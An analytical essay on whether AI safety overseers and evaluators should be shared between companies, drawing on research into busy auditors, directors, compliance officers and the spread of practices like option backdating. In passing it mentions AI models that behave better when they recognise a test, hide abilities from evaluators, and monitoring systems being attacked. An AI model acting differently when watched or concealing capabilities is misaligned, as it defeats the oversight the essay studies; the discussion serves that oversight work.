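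Goodwin and Wu (2016), in *What is the Relationship Between Audit Partner Busyness and Audit Quality?*, disagreed with the usual interpretation. Using Australian data from 1999 to 2010, they found no reliable link between a partner's number of clients and audit quality. They argued that no link should appear if partners choose the workload that suits them best.

Suppose one partner has an experienced team and can audit twelve companies properly, while another can manage only five. If both stop taking clients at those limits, their audits may be equally good, and a comparison between them will show no effect of workload, even though neither could take on three more companies without harming quality. The same selection problem affects studies of busy directors.

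Goodwin and Wu therefore looked at 2002 to 2004, when accounting scandals shook the Australian audit market and partners probably had more work than they had planned for. During those years, partners with more clients were less likely to give a company its first going-concern opinion.

Whether people chose their workload helps explain much of the difference between findings. Patent examiners don't decide how many hours they get, and food inspectors have limited control over their schedules. Both groups do less thorough work when time is short. The studies of directors that found clear harm mostly relied on events the directors had not chosen, such as the death of a colleague.

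This account fits the Chinese results less well, since they show harm without an obvious shock. Partners there may have less say over which clients they get, or they may face weaker penalties for a poor audit. Partners in general may also misjudge how much work they can handle. A single period of disruption in Australia isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

Even if partners choose the workload that suits them, it may not suit everyone who relies on the audit. A partner weighs the fee from another client against the extra effort and the risk of lawsuits or a damaged reputation. An AI evaluator that misses a dangerous ability may face smaller penalties than a partner whose audit fails, especially if outsiders never see the full results. The evaluator could then rationally take on more work than the public would want.

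Evaluators also can't control when work arrives. They can choose how many companies to work with, but developers set release dates, and a serious incident can require an urgent investigation at any time. An evaluator could perform well for years with five clients and still fail when three of them need help in the same week. A good record in quiet periods is weak evidence of how much spare capacity it has.

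### Which clients take up the time

Measuring a partner's workload by the number of clients assumes that all clients are equally demanding. Suzuki and Takada (2024), in *Audit quality and engagement partner busyness*, examined the sources of that workload more closely, using 57,513 annual observations of listed companies between 2004 and 2021. Japanese audit reports name the lead partner and any supporting partners, so the researchers could see how much senior help each audit had.

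For each company, they measured how busy its lead audit partner was with other clients by the audit fees those clients paid. They judged audit quality mainly by the company's abnormal accruals. Accruals are the parts of profit that don't match the cash coming in or going out, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. Managers have some freedom in estimating them, so unusually large accruals can be a sign that the auditor let managers distort the figures.

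Audits were worse when the lead partner had more work for other clients. The harm came from work for clients that had at most one supporting partner or that the audit firm had served for less than three years, and it was largest when both were true. Work for clients with more supporting partners or a longer history with the firm had no significant effect.

Understaffing one client's audit can therefore damage another's. If an AI evaluator assigns too few experienced people to a new developer, its senior staff may have to step in, leaving them less time for a developer the evaluator has worked with for years. That developer would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem, because its own arrangement has not changed.

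Suzuki and Takada analysed large and small audit firms separately and found this pattern only among clients of firms outside the Big 4, the four largest international accounting networks. In China, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the resources of large audit firms reduced the effect of a heavy workload. Big firms can move experienced people between clients and may have better systems for spotting an overloaded partner. An AI evaluator with a handful of specialists is probably more like the smaller audit firms, however good those specialists are.

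Abnormal accruals are an indirect measure, since a company's accounts can look unusual for legitimate reasons. Suzuki and Takada therefore also examined whether companies later had to correct their accounts, and whether auditors had issued a warning before a bankruptcy. The results were in the same direction, although the evidence that a longer relationship helps was weaker.

*Effects of new clients on the audit quality of an audit partner's existing portfolio* found that partners who gained a client did worse audits for the clients they already had, an effect distinct from that of having many clients. The harm came mainly from new clients that had switched audit firms. When a company stayed with the firm and changed only its partner, the rest of the team already knew the business, which probably made the new partner's job easier.

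Taking on new developers may therefore be riskier for an evaluator than working with many familiar ones. Testing five familiar developers could take less senior staff time than testing two familiar ones and a new one with different software, documents and security rules. It would be risky to rely on the same few people for important tests elsewhere during the first months of work with a new developer.

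The auditing results also make it harder to generalize from the earlier finding that food inspectors cited fewer violations at places they already knew. Familiarity seems to save auditors time, because they need to understand a complicated business before they can judge its accounts. Restaurants are simpler, so inspectors gain less from knowing them already. AI developers are more like the companies that auditors examine, which suggests that long relationships would help evaluators work faster, though they might also make evaluators less independent.

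### Officers who serve several firms part-time

At small investment firms, the part-time chief compliance officer, who makes sure the firm follows financial rules, is often an outside specialist. In November 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these firms, published an alert based on nearly 20 examinations of investment advisers and funds with outsourced officers.

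In the weaker arrangements, some officers rarely visited the firm and reviewed few documents when they did, which left them with little authority among its staff. Some relied on standard checklists that didn't fit the firm's business. Others let managers choose which records to review. The SEC's staff also found significant problems where one officer served numerous firms and didn't seem to have the resources to cover them all.

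The arrangements that worked better involved frequent contact, often in person. The officers understood the firm's business, had support from its managers and had direct access to the records they needed. Their annual reviews described what the firm was doing more accurately than reviews based on records that managers selected.

Twenty examinations are too few to measure how much harm sharing causes, and the SEC didn't compare these firms with similar ones that had a full-time officer. The alert is more useful for explaining how a part-time arrangement can fail. An officer with many clients can save time by using a generic checklist or accepting the documents that managers have prepared, but both make it easier to miss whatever is unusual about a particular firm.

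European data protection officers, a similar case, advise organisations on privacy law and check that the organisations follow it. The law allows an organisation to hire an outsider as its officer, and a group of companies can share one officer if each company can reach that person easily. The officer may have other duties if they don't create a conflict of interest. The officer must report directly to top management.

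In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, reported on a survey by 25 of them that drew more than 17,000 replies. The problems included a lack of resources, conflicts of interest and officers who didn't report to top management. The survey covered both full-time and shared officers, so it can't show that sharing caused these problems. It does show that officers don't always get the resources and access they are legally entitled to.

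These difficulties would be greater for a part-time risk officer at an AI company. The rules for investment firms are fairly settled, so a compliance officer can use much of the same knowledge for each client. But an AI developer might change a model, its safeguards and how its own staff use it between monthly visits. An officer with several such clients would have to keep up with the changes at each, and would be under strong pressure to rely on managers' summaries.

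What the officer could see between visits would then matter more than the number of days in the contract. An officer who came in two days a month but could read test results and incident reports at any time would probably catch more problems than one who came in every week and saw only what managers had prepared.

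## When knowledge from one company helps in monitoring another

An overseer who also works for a second company has less time for the first, but can learn things at one that help in monitoring the other. An evaluator who discovers that one developer's model behaves better when it recognises a test will know to look for the same behaviour in the next developer's model. Whether sharing weakens monitoring therefore depends on whether the extra knowledge makes up for the lost time.

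A monitoring synergy is the overall effect of work at one company on monitoring at another. It is positive if the knowledge gained outweighs the time lost, and negative if it doesn't. The studies of attention shocks found a negative effect on average, but the effect could still be positive for some pairs of companies. *Busy Directors* (Ljungqvist and Raff, 2017, revised 2018) presents a model of when to expect positive and negative synergies and tests it on US boards.

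### A model of one shared director

The model has two companies, A and B. One director sits on both boards, and a colleague sits only on B's. At the start, neither knows B's true condition, such as whether its accounts are wrong or a product is failing. Monitoring means gathering information about that condition, which helps the board make better decisions. B's chance of successful monitoring is the shared director's effort times skill, plus the colleague's effort times skill.

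Suppose something happens at A that makes the shared director monitor it more closely. The director learns more, which may make each hour at B more productive, but also has less time to spare, which makes each hour at B more costly. Ljungqvist and Raff combine the two effects into a net synergy, S:

S = λ × ΔV × (∂α/∂m) − τ

- λ is the director's incentive at B, meaning how much the director personally gains, in money or reputation, when B does well.
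- ΔV is the value of successful monitoring, meaning how much more B is worth when its board finds out what is going on.
- ∂α/∂m is how much each extra unit of work at A raises the director's skill at monitoring B.
- τ is the cost of lost time, meaning how much each extra unit of work at A adds to the cost of working for B.

A director who gets busier at A also works harder at B when S is positive, but cuts back at B when S is negative.

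Because the first three terms multiply, knowledge has little effect on a director who has little incentive to use it. For example, with a hypothetical incentive of 0.5, monitoring value of 0.2, learning effect of 0.5 and time cost of 0.03, the knowledge is worth 0.05, so S is +0.02 and the director does more at B. If the incentive drops to 0.2, the same knowledge from A is worth only 0.02, so S is −0.01 and the director does less at B.

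S describes the director's effort, which can differ from the quality of monitoring. A director who cuts back slightly at B may still find more problems there than before, because the work at A has made the remaining hours more productive. If nobody else on the board reacts, B is worse off only when the cut outweighs that gain.

But the colleague may well react to a change in the shared director's effort. On some tasks, such as looking for accounting fraud, a director gets further if other directors are asking questions too. A director may also feel less embarrassed about skipping the reading if others have skipped it. In these cases the colleague slackens when the shared director does, and economists call the two directors' efforts strategic complements. On other tasks, such as finding a new chief executive, one person's good idea may be enough. The colleague then has more reason to step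 in when the shared director does less, and economists call their efforts strategic substitutes.

The table gives the model's predictions for B when the shared director gets busier at A, provided the synergy is strong enough to matter.

| Colleague's reaction at B | Positive synergy | Negative synergy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | B gains | B loses |
| Moves in the same direction as the shared director | B gains | B loses |
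| Moves in the opposite direction, with limited skill | B gains | B loses |
| Moves in the opposite direction, with much greater skill | B loses | B gains |

The reversal in the last row requires a large gap in skill. If the colleague replaces half of the effort that the shared director withdraws, B's monitoring improves only if the colleague is roughly twice as skilled as the director. Likewise, B's monitoring can get worse when the shared director does more, if a very able colleague relaxes in response. On an AI safety committee, a busy member who is the best technical expert would be hard to replace, since colleagues from business or law are unlikely to be twice as good at judging a safety test.

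### What directors did when another company needed them

To test the model, Ljungqvist and Raff needed events that gave directors more work at one company for reasons unrelated to their other companies. They used the closure of research departments at 43 US brokerage firms between 2000 and 2008, which left 2,180 companies with fewer analysts following them. Analysts monitor a company from outside, so when it loses some of them, its board has more to find out for itself. The brokerages closed the departments because selling research had become less profitable, not because of the prospects of the companies their analysts followed.

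The data covered 34,823 directors at 4,057 companies. Ljungqvist and Raff measured effort by whether a director attended at least 75% of board and committee meetings in a year. At companies that had lost analysts, directors became about 0.27 percentage points more likely to meet this standard the following year. The change is small, but it confirms that the closures made directors busier.

Ljungqvist and Raff next looked at what the same directors did at their other companies. They called two companies informationally related if one's profits helped explain the other's after accounting for the market and the industry, and if this link was stronger than for the median pair. They also tried three standard ways of deciding whether two companies belong to the same industry.

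| Relationship between the two companies | Change in the chance of meeting the attendance standard at the other company (percentage points) | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | −0.37 | No (p = 0.075) |
| Informationally related | +0.65 | Yes |
| Not informationally related | −0.86 | Yes |
| Same industry | +0.26 to +0.71 | No |
| Different industries | −0.47 to −0.56 | Yes |

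Shared directors failed the standard only about 2.5% of the time. The effects are fairly large relative to that rate, with about a quarter fewer failures at related companies and a third more at unrelated ones.

The same-industry results matter most for AI because the leading developers are direct rivals, but these results are also the weakest. US competition law forbids directors to sit on the boards of direct competitors, so few directors in the data served two companies in one industry. In every version of the test, directors did significantly better at same-industry companies than at others, but the gain at same-industry companies was never significant on its own.

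The effect probably came through the shared director, because the average attendance of B's other directors didn't change. If an analyst's departure had deprived both companies of useful information and so given all their directors more to do, B's other directors should also have attended more.

Attendance is as crude a measure here as in Masulis and Mobbs's study. Directors who met the standard went to 99% of their meetings on average and those who failed it went to about 63%, so the measure picks up only serious absences. Attendance also can't show that directors used what they had learned at the first company, which Ljungqvist and Raff infer from where attendance rose and where it fell.

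*Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) provides more direct evidence that knowledge of an industry improves monitoring. Companies manipulated their reported earnings less when independent directors with experience in the industry sat on the audit committee, and chief executives received less excess pay when such directors sat on the pay committee. Directors can gain that experience in an earlier job, so the result supports choosing overseers who know the field but doesn't show that they should serve two companies at once.

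**Colleagues usually became less diligent too.** When a shared director failed the attendance standard at B, the other directors there became about 13 percentage points less likely to meet it. Ljungqvist and Raff estimated this using the shared director's past attendance, which let them separate the director's influence on colleagues from the colleagues' influence on the director. A simpler comparison gave only 1.1 points, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

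The other directors stepped in when the company was visibly in trouble. If an activist hedge fund (an investor that buys shares to press for changes) had targeted B, they were 3.6 points more likely to meet the standard when the shared director failed it. The pattern was similar after a share-price fall of at least 25% or a very large write-off. An AI company's safety problems may not be visible in this way. Other committee members would probably make up for a distracted colleague after a public incident, but they might do less while a problem was developing unnoticed.

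**Share prices reacted only to large shocks.** Across all 7,877 cases, B's share price barely moved when its directors got busier elsewhere, whether or not the companies were related. When closures affected at least five of B's directors at once, its shares rose by 0.74% if the companies were related and fell by 1.17% if they weren't. Only 186 cases were this extreme, and the fall was not significant at the 5% level. These results support the model less strongly than the attendance results do, although the difference between related and unrelated companies was in the predicted direction.

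### Contacts help with advice more than with monitoring

A director also gains contacts from a second board. Brown, Dai and Zur (2019), in *Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, weighed the value of those contacts against the time the board takes up. Like Hauser, they studied directors who lost a seat through a merger, but they also accounted for the contacts lost with the seat.

On average, performance, monitoring and the quality of strategic advice improved at the companies where these directors still served. But where directors had lost the most contacts, performance and advice stayed the same or got worse. The Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Zur works, reports that the team judged advice by research and development spending, the return on that spending, and how far investment departed from the expected level.

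For monitoring, however, the directors' workload mattered most. Their contacts had no significant effect on how well boards monitored financial reporting, according to *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, the three researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

This seems to conflict with Ljungqvist and Raff's finding that work at a related company can lead to more monitoring, but the two studies measured different things. Brown and her co-authors measured how well connected the lost board was, while Ljungqvist and Raff measured how much the two companies had in common. A seat on a prominent bank's board may bring a director useful introductions without helping them check a software company's accounts. For AI safety, the similarity of the work probably matters more, because an overseer needs to understand models and safeguards more than to know influential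 people.

Brown's team also found that companies improved less when the director with a lighter workload was a chief executive or finance chief. Executives may use the freed time for their main job. If Narasimhan gave up one of his other board seats, Novartis might benefit more than Anthropic's safety committee.

The distinction between advice and monitoring also helps explain why busy boards seem to suit young companies. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are busy boards detrimental?*, studied companies that had recently listed on the stock market. These companies have little experience of public markets and rely on their directors for advice. Busy boards were common among them and raised their value. The benefits were smallest at Forbes 500 companies, which are very large US businesses and probably need monitoring more than advice.

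In a 2011 draft, Field and colleagues reported that 49% of newly listed companies with venture-capital backing had busy boards. They quoted Marcie Black, an executive whose company had a director who sat on 19 other boards. Black said that 20 minutes with him was worth hours with a less experienced mentor, because he had seen almost every problem before. In *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, a summary for investment professionals, Bilney (2013) adds that the number of busy directors fell after companies listed, which would fit with companies needing less advice as they mature.

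The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Better directors or distracted directors?*, Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao studied non-US companies from 1999 to 2012. They found that busy boards were associated with lower market values overall but had a positive effect on value at young companies, which disappeared by the time a company was 11 years old. Busy boards hurt profits even at young companies, though less than at older ones.

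Young companies may choose busy directors partly because such directors interfere less, which could raise the company's value. In the theoretical model in *Busy Boards, Delegated Decision‐Making, and Misreporting*, Ramchandani and Lilge (2025) assume that a busy board is more likely to leave a decision to the chief executive. Shareholders may want this, because a chief executive who expects the board to make the decision has a reason to distort the information it receives. Less interference would be a poor reason to want a busy safety overseer, whose job includes stopping decisions that managers favour. But the model also raises a difficulty for dedicated overseers, because the more power they have over a release, the more managers gain by presenting test results favourably.

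Like the companies in Field's study, Anthropic is young and about to go public. But it is very large, and its safety bodies exist mainly to monitor. The benefits for young companies are therefore a better argument for putting experienced people on its main board than for sharing its safety overseers.

### How much knowledge has to carry over

None of these studies shows how much an overseer must learn at one company to make up for the time lost at another. In an invented example that gives a rough idea, an overseer has 400 hours a year and catches a given problem at a company with probability 1 − exp(−h/100), where h is the hours spent on that company. Each additional 100 hours removes about 63% of the remaining chance of missing the problem.

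An overseer who spends all 400 hours on one company catches the problem 98% of the time. If the overseer splits those hours equally among four companies, the chance falls to 63% at each. But if every hour spent at another company is worth a third of an hour spent at the company itself, the 300 hours spent elsewhere count as 100. Each company then gets the equivalent of 200 hours, and the chance rises to 86%.

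| Companies | Hours at each | Chance of catching the problem if nothing carries over | Chance if a third carries over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 200 | 86% | 93% |
| 4 | 100 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 40 | 33% | 80% |

A dedicated overseer who was half as skilled would also provide the equivalent of 200 hours and catch the problem 86% of the time. A company should therefore prefer a dedicated overseer who is more than half as skilled as the shared one. If no knowledge carried over between companies, a dedicated overseer would need to be only a quarter as skilled to match the shared one.

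A detection rate of 86% means missing the problem about seven times as often as a rate of 98%. In this example, a shared overseer can't do better than an equally skilled dedicated one unless an hour elsewhere teaches more about a company than an hour spent there, which seems unlikely for most problems. The usual argument for sharing is that equally skilled dedicated overseers aren't available.

When there aren't enough qualified overseers for every company, the public may prefer that companies share them, even though each company would be safer with its own. Suppose each of four companies has one serious problem and only one person is qualified to look for it. If that person works for a single company, they catch 0.98 problems on average and nobody checks the other three companies. If they divide their time equally among the four, they catch about 2.5 problems when nothing they learn at one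 company helps at the others, and about 3.5 when a third of it does.

The figure for ten companies is probably too optimistic, because an overseer is unlikely to learn as much from the tenth company as from the second. People with many posts may also pass on less of what they know. Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, found that companies with a director in common tended to copy each other's financial decisions, but less so when the director was busy.

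The example also assumes that every hour is useful from the start. If an overseer had to spend the first 60 hours at each company learning its systems, an overseer shared by four companies would have 40 useful hours at each. Without counting any knowledge carried over between companies, the chance of catching the problem would be 33%, compared with 97% for an overseer with one company. Evidence that new clients take up much of an auditor's time suggests that this could happen in practice.

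### How alike AI companies are

The one-third figure is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for AI companies. It probably varies a great deal by kind of problem.

Technical methods should transfer well between companies because the leading developers build similar kinds of models. If an evaluator finds a way to make one model reveal an ability it had hidden, trying the method on another company's model takes little extra time. Attacks on the systems that monitor AI agents are also quick to try at a second company, and METR has tested such systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

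An overseer who sees several companies can also compare them. Poberejsky (2023), in *Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation*, cites earlier research in which directors from related industries were less likely to reward executives for good luck. Similarly, an AI overseer who has seen one developer narrowly avoid an accident is less likely to be reassured by a clean record at another developer with the same safeguards.

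Knowledge of how a particular company operates is much less useful at other companies. An overseer may need to find out whether staff ignore alerts, who can switch off a safeguard, or whether managers tend to play down bad results. An overseer who learns that one company handles alerts well has learned almost nothing about the next. If no knowledge of problems like these carries over, a shared overseer in the example catches them 63% of the time, even if it catches technical problems 86% of the time or more.

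Evaluators who mainly test models have more to gain from working with several companies than board members or risk officers, who have to judge managers and internal procedures. The difference would shrink if evaluators took on more of that work. For example, an embedded assessor who examines a company's monitoring systems needs to know how its staff respond to warnings as well as how the software works.

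Ljungqvist and Raff's measure of relatedness is based on profits, so it doesn't show how similar AI companies are in ways that matter for monitoring. Two developers' profits could rise and fall together because they sell to the same customers, even if their safeguards had nothing in common. Two companies with very different finances could also have the same weakness in their models.

An overseer who has moved from one company to another, as Christiano has, doesn't have to divide their time between them, but knowledge from an earlier post goes out of date, and in AI this can happen within months. General skills, such as how to question a safety test, should last longer than knowledge of a particular company's models.

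### What confidentiality leaves

Even if AI companies are very similar, an overseer may not be free to use what they learned at one company when monitoring another, because companies want to keep their unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses secret from rivals.

Poberejsky studied companies in the same industry that shared a director until a merger ended the link. Afterwards, the companies' return on assets fell by about 3 percentage points, they worked on more similar technology, and they produced 17% fewer patents in the affected area. Poberejsky's explanation is that shared directors had told each company enough about the other's plans to avoid duplicating work and competing directly. This is good evidence that useful information passes between rivals through a shared director, but the companies gained from coordination rather than from better monitoring of managers.

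Apple and Google are the best-known example. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, also sat on Apple's board, and in 2007 Steve Jobs emailed him to complain that Google was trying to recruit Apple's staff. Schmidt passed the complaint to Google and told Jobs what the company had done. After the US Justice Department began investigating alleged agreements between technology companies not to hire each other's employees, Schmidt left Apple's board.

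Confidentiality rules reduce this danger, but they also reduce the benefit of sharing. In the model, they make the learning effect smaller while the overseer still loses as much time to other companies. If the rules made an hour at another company worth a tenth of an hour at this one instead of a third, the overseer with four companies would catch the problem 73% of the time instead of 86%. For example, Christiano's recusals at CAISI leave him little opportunity to use there what he learns on OpenAI's committee, but the committee still takes up his time.

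Whether an overseer can use knowledge from one company at another depends on how specific that knowledge is. Nobody can expect an evaluator to forget a better way of designing tests, but an evaluator clearly can't give one developer the details of another's unreleased model. Cases between these two are harder. For example, an evaluator who has found a new kind of failure at one company can test for it at the next without explaining why, but an unusually precise test could reveal that a competitor had the problem.

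Companies could avoid some of these difficulties by publishing what they learn about failures. Overseers that work for only one company could then use the same information, which would reduce one of the main advantages of a shared overseer. Sharing an overseer helps most when knowledge is too sensitive to publish but the overseer is still allowed to act on it privately. The amount of such knowledge depends largely on companies' contracts.

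To limit leaks, a company could also tell a shared overseer less about its own models. The overseer would then have less knowledge to take to other companies and would be worse at monitoring the company that withheld the information.

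## How shared directors and advisers spread practices between companies

An overseer who works with several companies can spread bad habits between them as well as useful knowledge. Researchers call it contagion when a practice, good or bad, passes between companies through a shared person or adviser. Typically, someone sees the practice at one company, notices that nobody objects and starts to think of it as normal. That person may then recommend it at a second company, or say nothing when managers there suggest it. If that person is an overseer, saying nothing may be enough to let the practice spread, because an overseer's job is to object.

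It is hard to prove that shared directors or advisers spread a practice, because companies often adopt the same practice for other reasons, such as a new law or a rival's published example. The most useful cases involve practices that companies kept secret, since outsiders had no document to copy.

### A secret way of paying executives

Stock options let an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the board grants the options. A company backdates options by falsely reporting an earlier grant date, when the share price was lower. Suppose the shares trade at $100 on the real date but traded at $80 three weeks earlier. Reporting the earlier date gives an executive with 10,000 options an extra $200,000 on paper. If the company had disclosed the discount, it would have had to record an expense, and the executive would have owed tax on the difference straight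 away.

*How misconduct spreads* (Mohliver, 2018) cites an estimate that 29% of US public companies had backdated options by late 2005. Almost nobody outside those companies and their advisers knew about backdating until the Wall Street Journal exposed it in March 2006. It is unlikely that so many companies invented it separately.

Company boards have authority over executives' options, so shared directors could plausibly spread backdating between companies. *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby, 2009) found that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that had already done so. The increase was about a third of the base rate. For example, if 9% of companies would start anyway (an invented figure), a link would add about 3 percentage points, so most companies with a link would still not backdate,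 and many without one would.

In a summary of the study, Bizjak and colleagues report that board size and independence had little connection with backdating, but companies were more likely to start backdating when their directors received options at the same time. Directors who were independent on paper may have had a personal reason not to ask questions.

Outside advisers can also spread a practice between companies. US companies need a lawyer's opinion when they register shares for an employee option plan, so the same law firm may see how several clients grant options. Dechow and Tan (2017), in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*, studied 123 companies that later corrected their accounts because they had backdated options. In an average year, 6.1% of companies that shared a law firm with a backdating company were backdating, compared with 1.9% of other companies. Differences in size,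 location and other characteristics explained much of that gap, but after accounting for them, the odds of backdating were still 53 to 88% higher for companies that shared a law firm with a backdating company.

The share of clients that backdated ranged from zero to about 14% among the 23 largest law firms in the data. Among the large audit firms, it ranged from 1.4% to 3.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

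Mohliver found that, before mid-2002, a company was more likely to backdate stock options if other clients of its auditor's local office did so. Backdating by clients of the same audit firm's offices in other cities made no difference. Mohliver's explanation is that colleagues in one office could talk informally about a questionable practice, while auditors in different cities mostly used official channels that left a record. Most AI evaluators are small enough to resemble a single office, so a relaxed attitude towards one client's shortcuts could easily spread through the whole organisation.

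Mohliver also interviewed 17 managers and auditors who had worked during those years. All knew colleagues who had benefited from backdating or advised others to do it, though none admitted direct involvement. One senior accounting executive remembered it as "pretty much standard practice" by 2002. The interviews fit the idea that backdating spread because insiders saw it as normal, although people have a motive to say after a scandal that everyone was doing it.

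### Manipulated earnings and the audit committee

Backdating is one way to misstate a company's accounts. Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2010), in *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion*, studied misstated earnings more generally, using 118 mostly large US companies that began manipulating their accounts between 1997 and 2001 and later had to correct them. A company had an estimated 1.96% chance of starting in a given year if it shared a director with another company that had started in that year or the previous two, compared with 0.98% without such a link. Linked companies were therefore twice as likely to start, although about 98% of them didn't in a given year.

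The link was stronger when the shared director sat on the company's audit committee, stronger still when that person chaired the board, and strongest when they chaired the audit committee. It was not clearly stronger when the shared director was the company's chief executive. The directors with the most power to stop manipulation therefore seem to do the most harm when they tolerate it. By analogy, an AI safety committee chair who had learned to accept weak testing elsewhere would be more dangerous than an ordinary board member with the same attitude.

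Good practice seems to spread too. The published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion* (2013), reports that companies were less likely to manipulate earnings if they shared a director with a company that didn't. The evidence for this in the 2010 version was fairly weak (p = 0.079). If the effect is real, an overseer who also serves a careful AI company could raise standards at a careless one.

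The published version also found that deliberate irregularities spread more strongly than honest errors. A merely careless director would probably allow both at every company, so the difference suggests that directors pass on a technique or a tolerance for using it.

### Did the practice spread, or did similar companies choose similar people?

Managers who want to manipulate their company's accounts may look for directors who won't stop them. Two companies with such managers could then share a director even though neither learned anything from the other. Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out.

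If companies recruited directors for their willingness to tolerate manipulation, the link should be strongest soon after such a director joins. Chiu and her co-authors found no sign of this.

If manipulation spreads by contagion, it should appear at a company only after a director has seen it elsewhere, whereas a director who is always lax should be associated with it at any time. Chiu's team first controlled for whether a company had, at any point in the period, a director with experience of manipulation, and the original link remained. They then tried a stricter variable, which marked the years when the board included a director who had that experience or would later get it. The estimated link was nearly as large as before but no longer statistically significant, so directors' lasting habits may explain part of the result. The 2013 version reports that the link also remains after controlling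 for fixed differences between companies and between directors, which strengthens the case for contagion.

Dechow and Tan tested whether companies hired particular law firms because they wanted help with backdating. They found that companies with a new law firm were no more likely to backdate, and that the link between backdating and sharing a law firm with other backdating companies was no stronger among companies with a new firm.

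When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors. Mohliver followed 476 of these clients. Those from Andersen offices where unusually many clients backdated stock options were more likely to backdate after the move, even after Mohliver accounted for whether they had done it before. The pattern came mainly from companies whose new auditors had few clients that backdated. A company looking for a lenient auditor would probably not have chosen such an auditor, so these companies had probably learned the practice earlier. The test can't fully rule out that risk-taking companies had already gathered at certain Andersen offices.

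Studies still disagree about whether shared directors spread backdating between companies. Bizjak's team found a clear effect. In Dechow and Tan's data, 20% of backdating companies shared a director with another backdating company, against 12% of the rest, but the difference was no longer significant once they compared companies with similar characteristics.

The two teams identified backdating differently. Bizjak's team looked for grants made at suspiciously good moments, which gave them a large sample but included some executives who were lucky. Dechow and Tan counted only companies that corrected their accounts, so they could be confident about those cases but missed companies that were never caught. Their test of directors included only 65 backdating companies, and some of the companies they treated as innocent may also have learned the practice from a director, so their result is weak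 evidence against directors spreading it. The result does suggest that looking only at board seats would miss an important way the practice spread.

### What makes a practice stop spreading

Shared directors can also help improve a company's accounting. Chen, Goh and colleagues (2012) found in *Spillover effects of restatements on the financial reporting behavior of board-interlocked firms* that, in the year after a company publicly corrected its earnings, other companies that shared directors with it made less use of the accounting adjustments that managers can manipulate. The improvement was greater when the shared director sat on the other company's audit committee, the same position that strengthened contagion in Chiu's study.

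Disclosure is the obvious explanation for the difference. While manipulation is secret, a director sees only its benefits. Once it becomes public, investors worry about the director's other companies. Chen and Goh found in *Contagion effect of restatements through common directorships* that those companies' share prices also fell after a restatement. In *Director interlocks and spillover effects of reputational penalties from financial reporting fraud*, Kang (2008) found significant damage at 45 of 244 companies that shared directors with companies accused of fraud.

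Disclosure could also explain another of Chiu's results. Companies were more likely to correct their own accounts if they shared a director with a company that had done so in the same year or the previous two. Misstatements may have spread between the companies earlier and only then been discovered, or a director who had been through one correction may have insisted on another.

But publicity can also encourage imitation. *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) examined 2,376 corrections to their accounts that US companies announced between 1997 and 2008. After an announcement, other companies in the same industry or area became more likely to start manipulating earnings, often in the same part of the accounts. This didn't happen when the first company faced SEC action or a class-action lawsuit. Companies seem to have learned from the announcements how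 to manipulate earnings and whether anyone would punish them for it.

The history of backdating suggests that the threat of punishment can discourage a practice even before it becomes public. In July 2002, after several accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US financial reporting. It required companies to report option grants within two days, which left them much less room to choose a date afterwards. The table shows Mohliver's estimates of how much more likely a company was to backdate if all the other companies in a group did so rather than none. In the years before backdating was exposed, the average chance that a company backdated was about 7.5%.

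| Period | What outsiders knew and did | Other clients of the same local audit office | Other companies in the same city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1996 to July 2002 | Practice secret, weak rules | +4.2 percentage points | No clear effect |
| July 2002 to March 2006 | Practice still secret, stricter rules | −3 points (weak evidence) | +9.6 points |
| March 2006 to December 2010 | Practice public and clearly illegal | No clear effect | No clear effect |

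Auditors seem to have begun discouraging backdating almost four years before the newspaper exposed it, while companies kept learning it from their neighbours. Auditors followed changes in the law closely and could see how many of their clients were at risk. The estimate for the middle period is only marginally significant, so the evidence that auditors discouraged backdating is weaker than the evidence that they had earlier spread it.

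These studies suggest that expected penalties matter more than disclosure alone. Kedia's team studied neighbours and industry peers, so their results can't show directly why companies with shared directors improved. Directors' personal reputations may have played only a small part. Ertimur and Maber found that directors of companies caught backdating lost votes and board seats at those companies, but didn't face similar penalties on their other boards.

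Shared overseers can spread lax practices between companies, which is a problem for AI safety because many commitments are voluntary. If a company admitted releasing a model before finishing its safety tests and faced no consequences, its overseers might conclude that they could accept the same at other companies they oversee. Rivals that share no overseers with the company could draw the same conclusion.

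### Where AI companies' safety frameworks came from

The best-documented practice that AI companies share is the safety framework, a published plan that describes which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and how it will respond. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger protections. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks.

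METR's influence went beyond the original idea. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says it has continued to help AI companies develop their frameworks. Its staff also contributed to two shared standards. STREAM covers what companies should report about their tests, currently only those for chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. In *Published company policies*, METR mentions example frameworks it has written, which it calls illustrative rather than recommendations, and offers to talk to companies considering a framework.

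METR advises on frameworks and also evaluates models from several companies that have them. It is the closest parallel in AI to the law firms in Dechow and Tan's study, except that its advice is about making companies safer and much of its work is public. These documents show that METR had influence but not how much, because they don't identify which company took which clause from it.

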